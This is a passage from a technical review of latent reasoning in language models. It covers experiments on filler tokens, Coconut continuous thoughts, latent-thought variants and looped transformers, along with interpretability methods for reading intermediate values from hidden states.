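| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

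Two interventions can produce similar gains for different reasons, and these gains are small compared with the noise. The unchanged Llama model scores 43.0% on MATH-500 in this comparison but 41.8% and 35.4% in the paper's other comparisons. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The kind of token also matters. Question marks lowered the Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 72.4% to 69.6%.

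An activation shift is a poor explanation for gains in models that answer immediately. Filler before the question would also shift the activations at the answer position, yet it hardly helped Opus 4.5 or the open models. When Shi and colleagues moved their tokens to the end of the input, accuracy fell to zero because the model just repeated them. This is another format failure, so it doesn't show whether the model could have used those positions.

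*From Noise to Diversity* describes a related effect, also in models that write out solutions. Adding random vectors to the input made the first few words of a solution less predictable, so repeated attempts used more varied approaches and at least one was more likely to be right. Models that must reply with a single number have no written solution that could vary in this way.

An empty position can also matter by serving as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to attend to something, usually the first few tokens, as the MIT HAN Lab explains. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how the 4,096th token of a text divided its attention. In all but the bottom two layers, the first token often received more than half. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend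 to the first token?* that this is useful because it stops the layers from mixing information between positions too much. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), a placeholder token added in training as a dedicated sink can improve a model.

Filler might help by providing more sinks, but the models in these experiments already have one in the first token, and if sinks explained the gain, filler before the question would work equally well. A more direct test is to swap the hidden states at the filler positions between two questions. The first token's hidden states are the same for every question because of the causal mask, so if filler positions were sinks of this kind, the swap would make no difference. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research on models that process images in which sinks carry information about the whole input, so the distinction between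 sinks and positions that hold information about the input isn't always sharp.

### A gain without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues also tested the computational explanation by making work on the question impossible. They changed the attention in Qwen3-235B so that filler positions could attend to one another but to nothing before them. The answer position could still attend to everything. These are the results on four-digit multiplication:

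| Test | No filler | Ordinary filler | Filler cut off from earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, counting | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| No examples, counting, separate runs | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The gain persisted in every row, so the filler positions can't have produced it by multiplying the numbers. The baseline without examples differs by more than 15 points between the two sets of runs, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret. But if the gain depended on access to the question, the values in the last column should have fallen back to those in the first, and they never did.

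Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may redistribute attention or have an effect through position. Ten solved examples also raised the score from 57.3% to 70.3% without any filler, so without examples the model must fail on many products that it can calculate. Filler may recover some of these much as examples do, perhaps by making the answer format clearer.

Results on the variable-counting task are more compatible with the gain coming from computation. All 17 types of filler helped Qwen3-235B, animal names much more than Fibonacci numbers. Baherwani and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct count from the hidden states averaged over the filler. At layer 75 of 94, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing. So the animal-name positions held more information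 about the answer, though a probe can find information that the model never uses.

They then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They copied the states at all 100 filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

| Layer | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
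|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference recovered | 95% | 111% | 79% | 40% | −13% | −6% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But copying all the states at layer 0 is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, so nearly full recovery there is expected. The decline in later layers is more informative, because it suggests that the answer position has already received whatever it uses from the filler by about layer 70. Copying a single position had no useful effect. The order of the filler also mattered. Placing 50 animal tokens before 50 Fibonacci tokens kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

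These experiments compare one kind of filler with another, so they can't show what filler adds compared with no filler. Baherwani and colleagues note that early activations could also influence later computation without containing any part of it. They did not repeat the attention block on this task.

### Inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Brauer and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gain comes from computation. They used three tools to study the hidden states of two models with clearer gains, and took most of their measurements on DeepSeek V3.

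**Attention weights** measure the share of each position's attention that goes to every other position. The answer position gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the system prompt and the solved examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that figure drops to between 3% and 4%, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and also attend to earlier filler. Information can therefore travel from the question through the filler to the answer. However, attention weights don't show what information a position passes on, and any added text would take some attention away from the question.

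**The logit lens** converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into token probabilities, which the model normally does only at the top layer. It shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Brauer and colleagues applied it to questions that add two atomic numbers. With ten filler dots, the first number was most visible at the early dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

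When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still present but their sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues infer that the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, since a model about to give a wrong answer will have some other number in its final layers. The presence of both atomic numbers is stronger evidence, because it rules out the possibility that the model failed to recall them in those cases.

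**Cache swaps** test whether the model uses this information. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93. The answers are 128 and 162. Brauer and colleagues ran both questions and replaced the keys and values cached at the Mozart question's dots with those from the Elizabeth question. They kept everything else the same, including the visible text. They then checked how highly the model ranked 162, the Elizabeth answer, among all possible next tokens.

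| Task | Pairs | Dots | Rank of donor's answer before | Rank after | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 500 | 100 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | 409 | 100 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one different | 405 | 50 | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |

Complete swaps were uncommon, partly because the answer position could still attend to the original question. On one-fact addition, they were more common (22%) when the model had answered the donor's question correctly and the original question wrongly. On the equations, the swap changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, usually to a number that was wrong for both questions.

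On two-fact addition, the effect came from the positions where the logit lens had found the fact. Swapping only the 12 positions that showed the first atomic number produced 93% of the full improvement in rank. Swapping the other 41 had little effect and never produced the donor's answer. If the swaps worked by disturbing the model, swapping the larger group should have had the larger effect.

These results rule out the idea that the filler positions are only sinks, or only shift activations by a constant amount. Their states differ from question to question, and the model uses the differences. But the filler positions could still be passing on information that the model worked out elsewhere.

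In the earlier example (ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the question 3da − 79), the model has to calculate 81 for da, then 243 for 3da, and finally 164. It can calculate 81 as soon as it has read the definition of da, but only the last line shows that 243 is needed. On problems that Brauer and colleagues' model answered correctly, the value corresponding to 81 was among the five most prominent numbers at the filler positions 95% of the time. The value corresponding to 243 was there 86% of the time, and the answer 65%. The number given in the prompt, here 51, was there only 22% of the time. So rather than copies of the question, the filler positions mostly held results, including some that the model could calculate only at the end of the question or later.

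Brauer and colleagues also compared where these intermediate values appeared under three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and written reasoning. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore looked like one ordinary pass spread over more positions, as expected if it adds parallel width but no serial depth. Brauer and colleagues present this as a visual comparison on one task, not as proof that the algorithms differ.

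Finding useful results in the filler doesn't establish that they caused a rise in accuracy. The model might do the same work at the answer position when there is no filler, so the filler would only change where the work happens. This is a real possibility, because in two-fact addition DeepSeek V3 recalled both facts at the filler positions and used them, but its accuracy rose by only 3 points.

### Which explanation fits which task

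Computation at the filler positions is the best explanation for DeepSeek V3's gain on the equations, and probably for its gain on one-fact addition. Kimi K2 shows similar intermediate values on two-fact addition, but the swaps were done on DeepSeek V3, not Kimi K2. Work on the question can't explain Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication, at least in the conditions where the gain survived the attention block. Activation shifts may explain small gains in models that write out solutions after meaningless tokens. Format failures explain the collapse of Qwen3.5-397B.

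The Claude and Gemini models have some of the largest gains on harder problems, but outside researchers can't inspect their hidden states. For Opus 4.5, the effect of the filler's placement is consistent with the gain coming from extra computation, and is evidence against it coming from a general shift in activations. It doesn't rule out an effect of the distance between question and answer.

A better control would keep the filler but remove what its states contain about the question. One could run DeepSeek V3 on several hundred systems of equations, average the cached keys and values at each filler position, and substitute these averages when the model answers a new question. The prompt, the number of positions and the general shift in activations would stay about the same. Averages are preferable because states from a single other question would push the model towards a wrong answer. They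 should also be closer to what the model normally encounters than the states produced by blocking attention, although averaging could produce unusual states too.

A second condition would have no filler but would increase the position numbers after the question, as if filler were there. The explanations predict different results:

| Condition | Work on the question | General shift or spare attention | Distance |
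|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filler | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Averaged filler states | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| No filler, later position numbers | No gain | No gain | Gain |

A mixture of causes would produce a partial gain. The experiment should include Qwen3-235B on multiplication, where the averaged states should keep the gain if the result from the attention block is right. Running both models on both tasks would also show whether the difference between them comes from the model or the task.

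### Reading the intermediate values

Where a model does compute at filler positions, an observer with access to its hidden states can recover some of the work. The heatmaps behind the logit-lens results require knowing the right intermediate values in advance, so Brauer and colleagues built a method that doesn't:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all questions, to remove tokens that always appear.
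3. Add up the scores over layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, which guesses the values without seeing the question or the answer.

One such list began with the Chinese word for boron and also contained "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np", which points to boron and neptunium, elements 5 and 93. The table shows how often the correct value was among the top two entries in the list, and how often it was among the top two guesses of the better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For two-fact addition, both values had to be in the top two. The table includes only questions that the model answered correctly.

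| Task | Model | In the list | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts added | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two facts added | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| A letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| A letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

When the judge received the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1% or less, so it wasn't guessing from the type of task. On two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, removing all words from the list and leaving only numbers reduced the judge's accuracy from 82.3% to 36.4%. Replacing the two correct numbers with random ones reduced it to 39.2%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list. But the judge was still right 39.2% of the time without the correct numbers,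 so it must sometimes work out an atomic number from an element's name. On the equations, which have no names to help, the judge contributed almost nothing beyond the list.

These tasks break down cleanly into values that have a name, such as a number or a city. The logit lens can't detect information that doesn't correspond to words in the vocabulary, or computation in the attention patterns. A goal or a plan would be harder to recover than an atomic number. Brauer and colleagues did not test models that had learned to conceal their intermediate results.

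## Hidden states fed back as the next input

Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) is Hao and colleagues' method of feeding a model's last hidden state back in as the next input. They call this hidden state a continuous thought. In later tests, models trained this way relied on their continuous thoughts for arithmetic, but they did just as well without them on the logic puzzles where the method did best.

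### How Coconut works and how it learns

Let e(x) be the embedding of token x, and hₜ the top layer's hidden state at position t. If the question ends at position i, the model computes each later state in the latent stretch as

hₜ = Transformer( e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁ )

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12 layers. Each fed-back state goes through all 12 layers again, so feeding back six states raises the possible serial depth from 12 layers to 84.

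Nobody knows what the right thought for a question would be, so training can't give the model examples of thoughts to copy. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and replace the steps with thoughts, one step at a time. In one GSM8K problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. With two thoughts per step, training goes through these stages:

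| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | Two thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | Four thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | Six thoughts |

If the solution has steps s₁ to s_M and the answer is y, the loss at stage k is

loss = −log p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M, y | question, thoughts)

The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to store the step it replaced, as long as it makes the rest of the solution easier to predict.

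Feeding hidden states back as inputs makes training slow. Normally the whole training text is available in advance, so the network can process every position at once. A continuous thought doesn't exist until the previous pass has produced it, so n thoughts take n + 1 passes in a row, and the gradient must pass back through all of them. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) found that with ten steps, this kind of training was about ten times slower than their own method, which runs in parallel.

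### What the controls leave for the recycled state

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. Each puzzle contains a list of rules such as "every dax is a wug". In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement about something's category is true or false, while in ProsQA it must choose which of two categories the thing belongs to. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require search, and it has more branches that lead nowhere than ProntoQA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

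| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Trained to answer at once | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens, no staged training | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Staged training, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Staged training, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

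On ProsQA, Coconut beat written chain of thought by almost 20 points, but so did a model trained in the same stages without extra positions. A model with pause tokens scored within 0.4 points of Coconut, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Feeding the hidden state back therefore accounts for almost none of the gain on ProsQA, and none on ProntoQA. Hao and colleagues accept that computation may not be what limits a model on these tasks.

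On GSM8K, by contrast, Coconut gained 17.6 points over answering immediately. Staged training alone accounts for 5.1 points, pause tokens add 2.5, and feeding the hidden state back adds the other 10.0. The pause version does about as much computation as Coconut, but in parallel rather than in sequence, so the 10-point difference is fairly direct evidence that serial depth helped. However, more gradual staged training might have narrowed the gap. In 2024, Deng and colleagues removed the written steps token by token and reached 30.0% with no extra positions, only 4.1 points below Coconut.

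Without staged training, the thoughts did not help on any of the three tasks. Pfau and colleagues' models also failed to learn 3SUM when trained only on dots and answers.

Coconut's gain on arithmetic has not carried over reliably to larger models. Amos and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of GPT-2, on similar problems. It scored 32.7% with Coconut and 34.1% when it answered immediately. They used the original code and mostly kept its default settings, which may not suit a different model.

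### Several search paths in one vector

When a model writes out its reasoning, each step has to name one thing. If every dax is both a wug and a zug, the model must pick one to follow, and the wrong choice may lead to a dead end. Hao and colleagues proposed that a continuous thought can hold both options at once, which would let the model search breadth-first, following all branches together.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed that this is possible by constructing a two-layer transformer that does it. The input is a list of arrows between n nodes, a starting node and two candidates, and the model must say which candidate the arrows lead to. Every node v has its own vector uᵥ, perpendicular to all the others. After c steps, the thought is

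thought = (1/√|V|) × Σ uᵥ, over every node v in V

where V is the set of nodes within c arrows of the start and |V| is their number. The first layer brings the two ends of each arrow together at one position. In the second, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts at a node already in the sum, and adds the nodes at the other ends. The feedforward network then removes noise and evens out the weights.

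Suppose a graph has the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, with A as the start and E and F as the candidates. One thought holds A + B + C and the next holds A + B + C + D + E, so the model follows both branches without choosing between B and C. At the answer position, it compares the second sum with the vectors for E and F and picks E, which is in the sum.

The number of thoughts needed equals the graph's diameter, the largest number of arrows on any shortest route. For written chain of thought with a fixed number of layers, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 6 would need six thoughts, compared with about 10,000 written steps. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning needs that many, since nobody had proved a lower bound.

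### Whether trained models search this way

Hao and colleagues looked for this kind of search by making Coconut switch to writing after one or two thoughts and checking which word it was most likely to produce next. In one puzzle, the most likely continuation after the first thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second thought it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from a different option, so the first thought hadn't committed the model to lempus. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

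A model that was merely unsure would also spread its probabilities, so the pattern needs a control. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on a GPT-2 model trained in the same stages with pause tokens in place of thoughts. This model showed the same pattern, although it has no recycled state to carry a search forward. The pattern reversed when they kept the recycled state but mixed up the order of the training stages, so it seems to come from the training schedule.

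*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) also found no search in pretrained models finetuned with Coconut. On puzzles with five steps, the final answer was already the most prominent category before the first thought and stayed so throughout. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the next correct step was the most prominent category until the end. Removing the thoughts from four finetuned models, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by at most one point.

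They did find signs of superposition in small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. The thoughts gave the most weight to the next correct node but also gave substantial weight to its neighbours. Removing the thoughts from a two-layer model cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates. That drop probably exaggerates how much the thoughts compute, because the model was trained to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, it may well name an early node instead of the answer.

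Width mattered more than depth in these models. Two models with about 15 million parameters each show the difference. The first, with two layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. The second, with 12 layers and hidden states of 320 numbers, scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without, so the thoughts made little difference. Zhu and colleagues' construction needs enough width to give every node its own direction, but the task has only 40 symbols, so 320 numbers should be plenty, and the narrow models probably failed for some other reason.

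Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining discourages superposition because it teaches a model to settle on one next word. They gave Pythia, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, equal mixtures of several word embeddings. Its predictions narrowed sharply in the last layers, whereas those of the same network with random weights stayed spread out. This is consistent with pretraining causing the difference between the finetuned models and the ones trained from scratch, but doesn't prove it.

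### Taking the thoughts away

Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from several GPT-2 models at test time. One of the models used CODI, a 2025 method by Shen and colleagues that has no stages. According to *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), the same network solves each problem with written steps and again with thoughts, and training pulls the hidden state next to the answer in the run with thoughts towards its counterpart in the written run. These are the accuracies in percent:

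| Model | ProsQA: with thoughts | Removed | GSM8K: with thoughts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Pause tokens as thoughts | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

The ProsQA result is convincing because three of the four models did as well without the thoughts as with them, even though their final training stage hadn't prepared them to work without thoughts. The unfamiliar format must also explain much of the fall from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K, since a GPT-2 model trained to answer at once gets 16.5%. The model trained with mixed-up stages improved without thoughts, perhaps because its training had continued to include fully written solutions and it went back to writing out its steps.

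Swapping hidden states avoids the format problem, since every position stays in place. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question, replaced its hidden states at chosen positions with those from a second question, and measured how far this moved the output towards the second question's answer. On ProsQA, replacing the thoughts had no effect, while replacing the states at the question's positions had a large effect. On arithmetic, replacing all six thoughts had the largest effect of any group of positions for both Coconut and CODI. So on arithmetic, the thoughts carry information about the particular question, and the model uses it.

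They don't regard the ProsQA thoughts as completely inert. Coconut's answers changed more often when they greatly amplified the part of each thought that the loss was most sensitive to than when they amplified a random part of the same size. But this only shows that an extreme change can influence the answer, not that the unmodified thoughts do.

### Chess moves and pictures

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) applied the staged method to chess with Qwen3-14B, a much larger model than GPT-2. The model learned from positions with written explanations in five sections, which training replaced with thoughts. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended first on whether the move was legal. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a model that reasoned in words and was trained with the same kind of reward. The model also stopped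 claiming checkmate when there was none, but the quality of its legal moves didn't improve.

Kshirsagar then altered the thoughts, both before and after reinforcement learning:

| Change to the thoughts | Effect on legal moves |
|---|---|
| One fixed vector in place of every thought | None detected |
| Random noise of the same magnitude | None detected |
| Thoughts removed, with or without padding to the old length | Small loss |
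| All zeros | Collapse, to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after |

A fixed vector contains nothing about the board, so the model can't have been relying on information in its thoughts about the position. The collapse with zeros doesn't contradict this, because an all-zero input is unlike anything the network received in training, and that alone could disrupt it. Testing the final model on ten times as many positions gave the same ranking and confirmed that removal slightly hurt performance.

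Kshirsagar concludes that the thoughts improved the model mainly by shaping its weights during training. The tests support the claim that the content of the thoughts doesn't matter at test time. They don't show that training with thoughts was useful, because no model went through the same stages with pause tokens or nothing in place of the thoughts. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, that kind of control nearly matched Coconut on the logic puzzles.

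Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. Three methods, Monet, LVR and Mirage, train a model to produce hidden states that stand for an imagined image, such as an enlarged detail. Li and colleagues found that these states were nearly the same whatever the picture and question, and became more alike with each step. When they replaced all of these states in Monet with the same vector, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others.

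They also had a model answer 30 questions about picture details from Monet's latent states alone. It did worse than a model that guessed from the text, but got 76.7% right when given the picture. The test was small, but its result agrees with the others. They then rewrote Monet's training data, replacing the imagined images with text descriptions. CapImagine, the model trained on this data, beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks. Intermediate steps evidently helped on these tasks when the model put them into words.

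### Reading the steps of a calculation

On arithmetic, where the thoughts matter, their content can be surprisingly easy to read. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cut the sequence of six thoughts short to see when the answer stopped changing. Coconut and CODI needed almost none of the thoughts on the logic puzzles, but about half to two thirds of them on GSM8K.

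They then applied the logit lens to each thought in the GSM8K models and kept the ten most likely tokens. Starting from the answer, they searched backwards for the numbers that produce it. In Carmen's problem, they looked for 30 and 40 at positions before 70, then for 10 and 3 before 30 and for 5 and 8 before 40, and found them all in Coconut's thoughts.

When it could also use numbers from the question, the search found a complete valid solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut got right and 71% of those that CODI got right. It found solutions borrowed from other problems only 7% and 2% of the time, even with five tries, so the lists weren't long enough to match just any solution. For five-step problems, the search found a complete valid solution only 38% and 20% of the time, though there were only 13 and 20 such problems.

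For wrong answers, the search found a valid solution only 36% of the time with Coconut and 24% with CODI. Some of this difference may come from the search method, which had to start from the correct answer. That answer was among the ten most likely tokens for only about half of the problems the models got wrong.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the results as evidence that the models solve these problems by the expected steps. But in Aswal and colleagues' controls, a model with pause tokens also had correct intermediate results at its extra positions, more often overall than CODI did, and so did a model trained only on written chain of thought. These intermediate results therefore show what a model has worked out, but not that feeding the state back made the calculation possible. The evidence for that is Coconut's higher accuracy than pause tokens on GSM8K, which Aswal and colleagues reproduced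 with a lead of 9.3 points.

### Thoughts with their own training targets

Coconut's training never specifies what a thought should contain. One response to the weak results is to give the intermediate states targets. Thinking States, a method from Amos and colleagues, uses short pieces of text as these targets. The model processes the question in chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk, a small added network takes the hidden states near the top layer and generates a thought such as "10 × 12 = 120", or nothing. Another added network compresses the text into a fixed number of vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk near the bottom layer.

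The sequence doesn't get longer, but results from high layers still return to low ones, so serial depth increases. Because the correct thoughts are available as text, training can insert them in advance and process all chunks in parallel. These are the results in percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Method | Arithmetic problems | Two-fact questions, facts taught in finetuning | Two-fact questions, facts already known |
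|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 60.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Answer at once | 34.1 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Coconut | 32.7 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Thinking States | 42.2 | 54.9 | 43.1 |

Thinking States matched chain of thought on questions that combine two facts, and ran about 1.2 times as fast. On arithmetic it ran 2.7 times as fast but recovered less than a third of the gain from chain of thought. Part of the shortfall is because the model starts calculating before the question appears, at the end of the problem. Also putting the question at the start raised accuracy to 48.7%.

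The method did best at keeping track of a changing state. A 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on stories with up to ten coin flips and tested on stories with up to 100. It was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 12.4% for chain of thought. But its thoughts pass through ordinary words, so this result is weak evidence about whether an unrestricted hidden state works well for reasoning.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) feeds hidden states back as inputs and trains each one to predict a token further ahead in the answer. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, this raised accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%, while the same number of pause tokens brought no gain. On ProsQA, the method scored 91.8%, against 82.5% with pause tokens. A version that gave only the last recycled state a target scored between the pause-token and full versions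 on Sudoku, so both the recurrence and the targets seem to help. In pretrained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results were mixed and overall no better than ordinary finetuning.

### Thoughts tied to word embeddings

Another possible problem with Coconut is that it feeds hidden states from the top layer into the bottom layer, which was trained to take word embeddings as input. These hidden states may be quite different from word embeddings. Many small models use the same table of vectors to represent input words and to predict output words, which keeps hidden states and embeddings fairly similar, but larger models often use separate tables.

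Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, therefore mix the hidden state with word embeddings:

thought = α × h + (1 − α) × Σ p(w) e(w)

Here h is the hidden state, p(w) is the probability that the model gives to w as the next word, and α sets the balance. The model still writes out its reasoning, and inserts thoughts where it has low confidence in the next word. Liu and colleagues finetuned Llama models on GSM8K and averaged the accuracy over four sets of arithmetic problems:

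| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 29.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Coconut | 25.2% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4% | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| The same, with hidden states only | not given | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| The same, with pause tokens | not given | 41.1% | 61.6% |

Coconut failed badly on the 8B model, the only one of the three with separate tables. Its thoughts for twenty different questions became almost identical after two steps. Unmixed hidden states also did far worse than pause tokens on this model, so a poor thought can be worse than an empty position. These results support the explanation that the bottom layer can't use the raw states, although the 8B model also differs from the others in size.

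On the 3B model, the thoughts beat pause tokens by 11.3 points but ordinary chain of thought by only 1.9. The comparison with pause tokens overstates the thoughts' value there because pause tokens lowered accuracy well below chain of thought, much as pauses before hard-to-predict words did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. On the 8B model, the thoughts gained 7.1 points over chain of thought, while Soft Thinking, which feeds back only the mixture of word embeddings and needs no training, gained 4.3.

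That mixture is often close to a single word. In a 32-billion-parameter model, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced the mixture with the embedding of the most likely word. The hidden states produced by the two inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. So the mixture probably doesn't work by letting the model follow several lines of reasoning at once.

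These methods all adapt an already trained model or train a small one on a single task. PonderLM-2 and the Latent Recurrent Transformer, which a later section compares with deeper networks, instead add continuous thoughts during pretraining.

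## Layers applied repeatedly at the same position

Looped transformers run the same layers several times at the same position, which adds serial depth without the extra positions that continuous thoughts need. Researchers have built looped language models with a few billion parameters and looped puzzle solvers with only 7 million. Accuracy usually rises over the first few passes and then levels off or falls, depending on how the model was trained to use them.

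### The state after each pass

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model called Huginn on about 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers turn the text into one vector per position, four core layers run repeatedly, and two closing layers produce the prediction. With r passes, the computation is

e = P(x)

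s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

prediction = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text, P, R and C are the opening, core and closing layers, and e and s each hold one vector per position. With 32 passes through the core, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

The vectors in e enter the core again on every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which has to use the data at each step to improve a guess. If e entered only at the start, the result would depend on the starting point. Starting from random numbers also pushes the core to reach the same final state from any starting point.

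Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler design in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained two models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, the other with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both run the whole stack of layers four times, and the output of one pass is the only input to the next.

### How many passes to train with

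A model that always trains with the same number of passes may work only with that number. Geiping and colleagues therefore drew a new number for each training step, from a distribution averaging about 32 with a long tail of much higher values. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

The first two training runs failed. In one, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical. In the other, the repeated layers learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so the model predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. The third run succeeded with different normalisation and a much lower learning rate.

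Ouro's developers began training it with eight passes but reduced the number to four after 3 trillion tokens because the loss spiked repeatedly. They suspect that small disturbances grow as the gradient travels back through many passes.

Further training can also turn an ordinary model into a looped one. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes converting a pretrained 16-layer model by repeating its middle four layers. The number of passes again varied between training steps, averaging 4, 8 or 32.

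### Deciding when to stop

Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time for recurrent networks in 2016. After each step, the network outputs a halting probability, and it stops once these probabilities add up to nearly 1. In 2019, Dehghani and colleagues used this method in the Universal Transformer, which applies one shared layer repeatedly and can stop at a different step for each position. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) explains that the Universal Transformer's training weights each step by its halting probability and adds Graves's "ponder cost", a penalty for taking more steps.

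Ouro has a similar exit gate. After pass t, the gate outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping at pass t is therefore

pₜ = λₜ (1 − λ₁) ⋯ (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last pass receives whatever probability is left. If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three passes, the model stops at passes one to four with probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09. In use, the model doesn't draw at random. It takes the first pass at which the running total reaches a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 gives two passes here and a threshold of 0.9 gives three.

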